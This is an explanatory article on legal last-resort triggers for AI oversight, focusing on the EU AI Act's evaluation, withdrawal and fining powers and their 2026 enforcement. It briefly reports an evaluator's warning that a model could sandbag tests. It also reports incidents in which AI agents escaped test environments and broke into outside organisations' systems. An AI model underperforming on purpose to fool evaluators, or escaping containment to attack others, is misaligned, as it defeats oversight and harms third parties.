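# Last-resort triggers for mandatory AI oversight

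## What a last-resort trigger is and how one is built

A last-resort trigger is a legal condition that allows or requires a government to impose a mandatory measure only when lesser measures are inadequate. In AI regulation, the measure might be a compulsory evaluation of a model, the withdrawal of a product from the market, or a limit on the computing power a developer may use. Until the condition is met, companies work under lighter measures, such as a code of practice or a voluntary pledge. Legislators in the European Union, Britain and the United States have written or proposed such triggers for AI. Financial regulators have had them for longer, and companies have challenged them in court.

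Suppose a country's largest AI developers have agreed to give a public regulator thirty days to test each new model before release. Parliament likes the arrangement but does not want to depend on it, so it passes a short act that allows the regulator to order an evaluation. The regulator may do so only if the developer has refused access for two releases in a row and there is also credible evidence that its model could help someone attack a power grid. Before signing the order, the regulator must hear from the developer, consult the national cybersecurity agency and publish an estimate of the evaluation's cost. The order lapses after twelve months unless the regulator renews it based on new evidence.

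The act has six working parts. Voluntary testing is the *softer measure*. The two refusals make up the *failure test*, which determines when the softer measure has failed. The evidence about power grids belongs to the *risk test*, which sets what danger the regulator must show and how strong the evidence must be. Other laws can define the danger much more broadly. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk", which it ties to the most capable general-purpose models, those able to do many kinds of task. The hearing, the consultation and the cost estimate are *procedural duties*. The compelled evaluation is the *mandatory measure*, and the twelve-month lapse is the *exit condition*. A legislature can leave some of these parts out, but without a risk test the regulator could impose the mandatory measure on a developer whose models endanger nobody, and without a failure test it could do so to one that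 had cooperated throughout.

Failure is harder to prove than the invented act suggests. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on how well their public actions matched their commitments, and noted that voluntary measures often lack any mechanism for monitoring whether they are carried out. Without monitoring, a regulator has little evidence to prove a failure. Developers also revise their pledges unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes, and a developer cannot breach a promise it has already replaced. A failure test worded as "breach of the commitment" would miss that case. It is safer to write the expected conduct into the statute, such as thirty days' access, and hold companies to that.

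### Discretion, automatic triggers and reserve powers

The word "may" in the invented act makes its trigger discretionary, so an official still decides whether to act once the conditions are met. An automatic trigger imposes the measure, or makes it available, as soon as someone crosses a published numerical threshold, such as a set amount of computation in a training run.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a trade-off between mechanical thresholds and functional criteria. A regulator can verify a mechanical threshold, such as a ceiling on cumulative computation, but the threshold may catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. A functional criterion, such as whether a system has access to sensitive infrastructure, fits the danger better but makes the regulator depend on what the company reports about itself. An automatic trigger generally needs a mechanical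 threshold, because someone would have to use discretion to judge whether a system meets a functional criterion. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that publishing a numerical threshold may also lead labs to race to cross a capability milestone or conceal their progress towards it.

AI developers' safety frameworks already contain similar triggers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and monitoring. These commitments are softer than a legal trigger because the company writes the threshold and can amend it.

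Both kinds of trigger rely on a reserve power, which a legislature grants in advance and officials leave unused until the conditions hold. A minister who promises to legislate if voluntary testing breaks down has no such power yet. The bill would still need parliamentary time and a majority, quite possibly during the dispute that prompted it, and companies could lobby against it at every stage. With a reserve power, the legislature has already passed the law. The remaining doubt is whether the official will act, and an automatic trigger removes most of that doubt.

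### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the classic argument for keeping a harsh measure behind a soft one. The argument starts from the mixed motives of businesses. Some firms obey the law only when it is profitable, most obey most of the time because it is the law, and the same manager may lean either way on different days. Regulators who only persuade invite calculating firms to cheat, but punishing from the outset insults willing firms, breeds organised resistance, and spends money on litigation that could have funded inspections. The book cites Chester Bowles's wartime experience at the US Office of Price Administration. Bowles estimated that 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to the evaders was credible.

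Their answer is tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then retaliates, then forgives once the firm complies again. John Scholz had reached the same rule from a purely economic model in which regulator and firm play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Forgiveness is the theoretical case for an exit condition, because a firm that will stay under compulsion whatever it does has no reason to improve its behavior.

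The enforcement pyramid adds intermediate steps to this. Persuasion is the base, where most of the activity takes place. The steps above it are a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally revocation, each used less often than the one below. A second pyramid applies to a whole industry and starts with self-regulation. The next step is enforced self-regulation, under which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies them and intervenes when private enforcement fails. The top two steps are ordinary command regulation, first with discretionary punishment and then with punishment that officials cannot waive. Escalation also discourages stalling, because a firm that can always negotiate will put off compliance unless holding out brings heavier penalties. A last-resort trigger sets in law the point at which the regulator may move up a step.

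The main objection to powers held in reserve is that a threat nobody believes has no effect. Ayres and Braithwaite raise this objection themselves. An agency whose only effective sanction is to take a television station off the air can almost never use it, because the public would find it monstrous for any ordinary offence. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite says such agencies' implied plea to "cooperate or else" has little credibility, and that the problem is worst where the single sanction is most drastic. An AI regulator with only voluntary testing and a market ban would have the same problem.

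The state can add the missing intermediate steps, or it can give up its discretion over whether to act. Ayres and Braithwaite compare non-discretionary punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show the enemy that it cannot retreat. This is the best argument for automatic triggers, but it has to be weighed against the fact that they match the danger less closely than discretionary ones do.

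The evidence for the pyramid as a whole was thin when its inventors proposed it. A survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies had found a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but they concede that the data could not show whether the agencies achieved their goals. They also draw on Keith Hawkins's study of British water-pollution inspectors, who won compliance by bluffing about how terrible a prosecution would be, even though the fines were trivial. Firms' belief in a severe sanction may therefore matter more than the sanction itself, at least until a litigious firm tests it. *Responsive regulation*, a page on Braithwaite's own website, lists later research that he regards as evidence of effectiveness, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate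 crime deterrence.

### Whether the threat of law makes self-regulation work

The American credit card market provided a natural experiment in November 1991. On 11 November President George H. W. Bush said he would like to see card rates fall. One business day later the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers charged 19.8%. No reserve power backed the vote. The House still had to agree, and by 19 November the White House had retracted Bush's remark and passage looked unlikely.

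Even so, *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market* (Stango, 2002) found that shares in the largest issuers lost more than 10% over a ten-day window. Average card rates fell by over half a percentage point within a year and by more than two points within three. The big, politically visible issuers cut their rates more than the small ones. Stango warns that there were other reasons for rates to fall in the 1990s. The threat had also faded by the end of April 1992, so it can hardly explain the whole three-year decline.

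Share prices provide stronger evidence. When an issuer announced a rate cut during the threat, its own shares rose and so did its rivals'. At other times, a cut did little for the issuer's shares and slightly lowered its rivals'. Investors apparently thought that one bank's restraint made a cap less likely for everybody. According to Stango, a threat leads firms to restrain themselves only if restraint makes regulation less likely. If they cannot influence the chance of regulation, the threat lowers their value without changing their conduct. A failure test links restraint to the chance of regulation, but a trigger that depends on risk alone does so only to the extent that developers can reduce the risk themselves.

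The same link gives each firm an incentive to let the others make the sacrifice. Suijs and Wielhouwer's *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* models firms that disclose more in order to avoid stricter disclosure rules. The firms mostly disclose just enough to prevent the rules, and free-riding may cause the effort to fail.

Much of the other evidence comes from pollution control. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) found that American firms cut toxic releases where the threat of regulation was greater, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) found that the threat of legislation in Europe made industry willing to regulate itself. Economists have modelled the bargain since at least *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson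 and Miceli, 1997), in which a background threat of legislation induces polluters to join a voluntary agreement. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) argues that some agreements may instead be weak tools that governments use because political opposition has ruled out a tax. On that account, a voluntary scheme is a sign that no credible threat exists.

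The widest count is in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), published by the RSPB. The RSPB is a British conservation charity that campaigns for environmental law, so it had a stake in the findings. Its researchers scored 161 voluntary schemes on up to three measures: how ambitious the targets were, how far participants met them, and how many firms joined. About 82% did poorly on at least one. Among schemes that ran alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored medium or high on everything assessed, against 8% of the rest. However, "the rest" includes schemes for which the researchers lacked information about any threat, and for the vast majority of schemes they could not say whether the scheme had caused the changes they saw. Even among schemes with other policies or a credible threat, about two-thirds did poorly on at least one measure.

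A credible threat can also do damage. In the 1990s a group of European transport firms worked in a technical committee on a common freight container, and by May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on its basic dimensions. In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed up the process by hinting at coercive legislation, and industry believed the threat. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, reports that the self-regulatory process began to fail immediately afterwards, and argues that the threat had exposed a technical negotiation to political contest. This is a single case, and most of the studies above point the other way, but it suggests that a regulator should be wary of threatening legislation when a softer measure is already working.

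### Proportionality and cost-benefit duties

Once a trigger's conditions hold, the regulator still has to decide how far its measure should go. EU law governs that choice through the principle of proportionality, which Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, summarises as not exceeding what is necessary to achieve the objective. Lawyers usually apply the principle in three steps: the measure must be able to achieve its aim (suitability), no milder measure would work as well (necessity), and the burden must not be excessive in relation to the aim. With a failure test, the legislature in effect writes out the necessity step in advance by specifying what will count as proof that the milder measure was not enough.

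A cost-benefit duty instead requires the regulator to estimate a measure's costs and expected benefits, in money where possible, and weigh them against each other before it acts. The two standards can give different results. Suppose the compelled evaluation in the invented act costs £2 million and should avert £10 million of harm. It easily passes a cost-benefit test, but the evaluation fails on necessity if a £100,000 request for documents would have revealed the same flaw. The reverse happens where the harm has no agreed price. A court can find it proportionate to restrain a model that discriminates among job applicants without anyone putting a monetary value on the discrimination, and Teichmann notes that the AI Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms to fundamental rights. A regulator with a strict duty to quantify such harms might never complete the assessment it needs before it can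 act.

Safety engineers use a standard between the two. A risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would grossly outweigh the benefit.

British practice in the 2010s combined several of these ideas. As the RSPB describes it, departments could regulate only after showing that alternatives such as voluntary codes would not meet the objective, and an independent committee checked their estimates of the cost to business. From 2013, under a "one-in, two-out" rule, departments also had to find savings worth double the net cost of any new regulation. This rule is a cap on costs, since it does not count the new regulation's benefits. For AI, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends writing cost-benefit reviews into statute to guard against strict rules that slow useful research or push it underground.

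### Acting now or waiting

The case for a last resort comes down to a comparison that fits on one line. Let a mandate cost C, counting the regulator's expenses, the developers' and the value of anything that reaches the public late. A government that imposes the mandate today pays C for certain. If it waits, the softer measure fails with probability q. Society then pays C after all, plus the harm D that the delay has allowed. If the softer measure holds, waiting costs nothing. So waiting is cheaper when

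q(C + D) < C.

If C = 100 and q = 0.2, the mandate costs 100. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 400 = 80 if D is 300, so it is the better choice, but if D is 500 the expected cost rises to 0.2 × 600 = 120 and the mandate is better. The break-even point is D = 400, or C(1 − q)/q in general. With a failure rate of one in five, acting early is therefore better only when the harm of delay is more than four times the cost of the mandate.

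The result is very sensitive to q, which depends partly on the trigger itself. If a believable reserve power halves the failure rate to 0.1, the break-even harm rises from 400 to 900, and waiting becomes attractive in many more cases. If everyone knows the power is a bluff, q stays the same or rises. The RSPB's figures, read crudely as failure rates, would put q at about 0.66 even for schemes backed by pressure, and the break-even harm at only about 52. That reading is too harsh, since a scheme can score poorly on one measure and still do some good, but an assumed failure rate of one in five still needs a reason behind it.

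False alarms raise the expected cost of waiting. Suppose the trigger fires one time in ten when the softer measure is working. The government then pays for a mandate it did not need, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 to the expected cost. With D at 300, the total rises from 80 to 88, and the break-even harm drops to 360. This calculation leaves out the resentment of a cooperative firm that is put under a mandate, which on Ayres and Braithwaite's account makes the next voluntary arrangement more likely to fail.

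Late detection usually matters more. If harm builds up at 50 a month from the day the softer measure fails, the government has eight months to notice, complete its procedures and act before waiting turns out to have been the wrong choice. In the invented act, the regulator needs two refusals in a row. If the developer releases a model every six months, the second refusal comes six months after the first, which leaves two months for the hearing, the consultation and the cost estimate. A generous failure test and careful procedure may each be sensible, but together they can use up all eight months.

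Irreversible harm changes the calculation most, because a late mandate can stop further damage but cannot undo what has happened. If D is again 300 and a failure has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a permanent loss worth L, the harm of delay becomes 300 + 0.05L. It reaches the break-even point when L is 2,000. If L is 10,000, the expected loss is 180 from waiting and 100 from acting now. Nobody can estimate L with much confidence, which makes a numerical cost-benefit duty awkward to apply. This is one reason EU law also recognises a precautionary principle, under which the state may act against severe harm before the science is certain.

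Uncertainty does not always favour early action. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argues that informal threats are best justified when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, since a formal rule would settle matters too early. The RSPB concludes nearly the opposite, that voluntary schemes are unsuitable for risks that are persistent, irreversible or poorly understood. They can both be right if the choice depends on which mistake the government could repair. The government can usually amend a premature rule, though a company that has closed a product line because of it may not come back. If the danger is similarly repairable, the government has room to wait and learn, but if it is not, a failure test that requires a visible breakdown first may be satisfied only by the event it was meant to prevent.

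## The EU's powers to evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union already has reserve powers over the most capable AI models. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives them to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises them through its AI Office. Providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the market, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, ask the provider to change it or take it off the market, and impose fines.

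### Which models carry systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

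"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this definition is relative, an older model could stop meeting it without becoming any safer. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of systemic risks: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. It adds that a model behind the state of the art may still pose such risks, for instance because very many people use it.

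Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also sets a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A provider may contest the resulting classification by showing that, given its capabilities, the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The legislature expected the threshold to become outdated, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Crossing the threshold automatically triggers only a legal status, which brings duties to assess and mitigate risks and makes the model easier to evaluate.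 Restricting or withdrawing the model requires a separate decision.

*Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) objects to the definition on constitutional grounds, arguing that ideas such as harm to "society as a whole" are politically contested. Companies interpret these ideas when they assess their own risks, and the Commission interprets them again when it supervises the companies. EU law reserves essential political choices for the legislature. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the legislature may delegate only the non-essential elements of a law to the Commission, and the *Meroni* doctrine, from a 1958 court case, limits the discretion that institutions may hand to outside bodies. Palumbo adds that the Commission's guidelines explain how a model acquires systemic-risk status, but not what a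 systemic risk is or how to assess one.

This matters for the triggers because the Act's risk test depends on the definition. The objection is strong for a harm such as a chatbot's effect on public debate, where people disagree about what counts as damage, but much weaker for a model that breaks into another company's servers. A provider that had to withdraw a model over its effect on public debate could reasonably ask a court to examine the definition as well as the decision.

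### From an alert to an evaluation

A case can begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the members. With 60 members, that is 31 votes. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, but an alert only prompts the Commission to look into the matter. The Commission must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also start a case without an alert.

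The next step is usually a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers for the documents that the Act obliges them to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to show that a softer measure has failed or that anyone is in danger. Its request must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

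The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, before requesting access to the model, and before requesting a measure. The Act uses "may" each time, so a provider could not overturn a decision merely because the Office had skipped the dialogue. As a matter of policy, however, the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says that the Office may use its powers where dialogue is "not sufficient". That amounts to a requirement that dialogue fail first, but the Commission set this requirement for itself and can change it. A provider would struggle to enforce it in court.

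The European Commission's *Article 92*, on evaluations, contains the only explicit failure test in the sequence. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". The Office therefore does not have to prove bad faith. A company can meet the condition by refusing to answer, or by answering honestly when documents cannot settle the question, such as whether a model conceals its abilities during tests. This avoids the difficulty of proving that a company has broken a voluntary pledge.

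The Office does not have to meet the failure test for a model with systemic-risk status. It may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. This wording makes an alert the typical reason for an evaluation but does not require one. The Office also needs no earlier request for information and no specific evidence of danger. Since a model normally acquires the status by crossing the compute threshold, the Office can legally evaluate any of the largest models on this ground. It must consult the Board first, whether it relies on this ground or on the failure test.

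### The missing test for withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request measures from a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. It may ask the provider to mitigate a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also reaches copies customers already have.

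The text sets no further condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, this inverts the enforcement pyramid, because the Commission must test a model before it can ask for an extra safeguard but could ask for the model's withdrawal without testing it. The drafters may have left the condition general because withdrawal can be used to address either a breach of the rules or a systemic risk, but the article does not include this explanation.

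Oddly, the list also limits the power to request compliance to Articles 53 and 54, leaving out Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider's risk assessment is careless but nobody has evaluated its model, the Commission cannot use this power to ask for a better assessment. It has to evaluate the model and raise a serious concern, restrict the model, or seek a fine.

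Proportionality fills part of the gap, because it binds every EU institution whether or not a particular article mentions it. If a filter on biology questions would remove the danger, withdrawing the whole model is unnecessary, and a court should annul a Commission request to do so. The principle therefore supplies a hypothetical failure test, in which the Commission has to explain why a milder measure would fail but does not have to try it first.

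The principle adds less to the risk test. It doesn't set how strong the evidence must be or require it to come from an evaluation. EU courts also tend to give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions and to intervene only if it has made a manifest error. A prudent Commission would still evaluate the model first, since it would otherwise have little evidence to show a judge. Being able to act without an evaluation is most useful in an emergency, when a full one would take too long. That may be a good reason for leaving the gap, but a better-drafted article would have limited the exception to emergencies.

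### Whether a request is binding

In practice, a provider may not decline a "request". The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a requested measure, fails to comply with an information request or withholds access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. *Recital 169*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the legislature meant the fines to enforce requested measures.

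A fine may still be too small to secure a withdrawal. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes €1 billion a year in profit from the EU. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the provider refuses to withdraw its model for a year and pays the maximum, it is €400 million better off than if it had complied and lost its EU business. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse, but each decision would need fresh findings and another hearing. A daily penalty would solve this, but Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" only in passing and gives no grounds, procedure or maximum for them.

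A provider can also settle by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider then avoids a contested measure, and the Commission gets enforceable duties without having to prove an infringement. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. Article 93 provides for commitments only during a structured dialogue, which is optional, so the Office loses the chance to settle if it skips the dialogue.

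### Consultation, hearings and costs

The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but Article 90 requires the Office only to inform the Board of a requested measure. Member states therefore have a right to give their views before the Commission tests a model, but not before it asks for the model's withdrawal.

The provider has better protection. A clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 18, an authority must tell a business the exact grounds for a measure and hear its response before acting, normally allowing at least ten working days. In an urgent case, the authority may act first and hear the business afterwards. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond.

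The Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act. It has wider powers than usual over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. It can annul other decisions, such as a request to withdraw a model, if they are unlawful, but it cannot replace them with measures of its own.

None of these articles expressly requires a cost-benefit analysis, so the Commission does not have to estimate what a withdrawal would cost the provider, or the hospitals, software firms and other customers that have built services on the model. Those costs are relevant to proportionality, but only as one consideration in a legal judgement, and a court would not expect a figure. This makes the trigger quicker to use, but the Commission could withdraw a widely used model without anyone having estimated the losses to the businesses that depend on it.

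### The procedural regulation of July 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out much of the procedure. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had commented on the draft in April. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supported the main provisions and proposed seven changes.

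The regulation makes evaluations considerably more intrusive than the Act's wording suggests. The Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses a model) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation adds the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its behaviour) and the computers that host it. Evaluators may get every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

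To support this breadth of access, Uuk cites METR, an independent evaluator that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing. The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and testers who see only a model's answers may never be able to substantiate one.

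The regulation also creates a faster trigger. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. It does not have to evaluate the model or consult the Board.

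Uuk welcomed the power to order interim measures but asked the Commission to confirm that it covers models already on the market and to keep it available after proceedings have opened. The final text does neither. The Commission can order interim measures only "before opening proceedings", so if a danger becomes urgent during a case, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

The interim power may be legally vulnerable too. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, which is supposed to carry out a law rather than add to it. The AI Act authorised the Commission to set out how evaluations are arranged and what safeguards apply in proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that a power to keep a product off the market goes well beyond both. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only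 sets out the procedure for urgent cases. Enforcement is also uncertain, since Article 101 lists fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders.

The Commission adopted some of the Institute's other requests. The final text requires outside evaluators to declare their interests, which the draft did not, and lets the Commission dismiss an evaluator whose independence comes into serious doubt. The Commission did not adopt a twelve-month ban on evaluators joining AI providers afterwards, a duty to publish summary findings, or rules on how long an evaluation should last. It also did not add explicit protection for the identity of companies that complain about the model provider their own products depend on. Uuk had also asked for rules on periodic penalty payments, and the final regulation mentions these payments but sets no rules for them.

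The last proposal was for access to versions of a model without safety mitigations, which show what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The final text does not mention these versions, but employee-level access would probably include them.

A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and experts can see the Commission's file. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each step in an investigation, including an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period. The maximum is ten years, not counting time spent in court, so conduct in August 2026 could lead to a fine as late as August 2036.

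The rules for ending a case or a withdrawal favour the Commission. It may reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, if the measures prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Neither the regulation nor the Act sets an expiry or review date for a withdrawal, so a provider that has fixed its model must either persuade the Commission to lift the request or go to court.

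### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers took effect just after two incidents of the kind they were meant for. In mid-July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials said at the time that they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally".

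The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026).

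The letters bore the title "Simple request for information". For some AI products, EU law distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models, and the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission thus followed its own policy in the copyright cases, because it used compulsion on companies that had not joined the informal process.

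In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that it acted on the scientific panel's advice, although advice is not a qualified alert, which needs a majority vote. A second-hand account on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*, reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient. If that is right, the requests came after a softer measure had failed, though the Act did not require one.

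The incidents also exposed a gap in the Act's coverage. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the summer's attacks happened during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The duties for systemic-risk models partly support the Commission's position, because they cover risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the power to withdraw a model from the market is of little help against one that was never on it, so the Commission would have to rely on evaluation, mitigation and fines.

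By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly done no more than request information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings can end in a fine, and the Commission may open them without first taking the intermediate steps of evaluating a model or requesting a measure.

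### Early use or restraint

Supporters of early enforcement worry that the powers will lose their force if nobody sees them used. Before August, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to act "with confidence and resolve". In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no "warning shot". Otherwise the Commission could become another "benign big gun", a regulator with strong powers that it rarely uses.

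One argument for restraint is that companies have cooperated. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, and most of the large providers have signed the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. If the Commission answers an early disclosure with a heavy fine, the next company may wait for legal advice before reporting an incident. Aggressive early enforcement could also lead developers to delay releases in Europe. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models in testing. If the Commission lost its first case on that point, it would reveal a limit on its powers that many providers might otherwise never have tested.

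American pressure is a weaker justification for holding back, though it probably has a strong influence in practice. In July, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If providers believe that such threats work, they will take the Commission's own threats less seriously.

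The Commission may also lack the staff to move quickly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations. An official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people, out of 145 in the whole AI Office, and that the Commission had proposed another 38 posts to help with enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. The research group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can hire outside evaluators and is building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. But a few dozen people cannot run deep evaluations of every leading model while also preparing cases for court.

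Evaluating one or two models would be a sensible next step. It would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, without punishing companies that came forward. It would also supply the evidence the Commission needs to request mitigation or to defend a withdrawal in court. The main argument against it is that a long evaluation would leave the danger in place if the agents that attacked outside companies in July could do so again. In that case, the Commission would do better to seek binding commitments on test security straight away.

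## EU rules that take effect if industry codes or standards fail

The AI Act gives the Commission two reserve powers that would affect every provider, unlike an evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine, which affects only one. The Commission may write general rules if the code of practice for general-purpose models fails, or if the European standards bodies do not produce a usable technical standard. Neither power has a risk test, because the legislature had already decided that providers must manage certain risks. The Commission only has to show that the agreed way of working out the details has failed.

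### The code of practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models do not specify which tests a provider must run or how good its safeguards must be. A code of practice supplies that detail. Under Article 56(9), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If the drafters could not finish it by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose "common rules" covering the same duties. It would use an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states votes on first.

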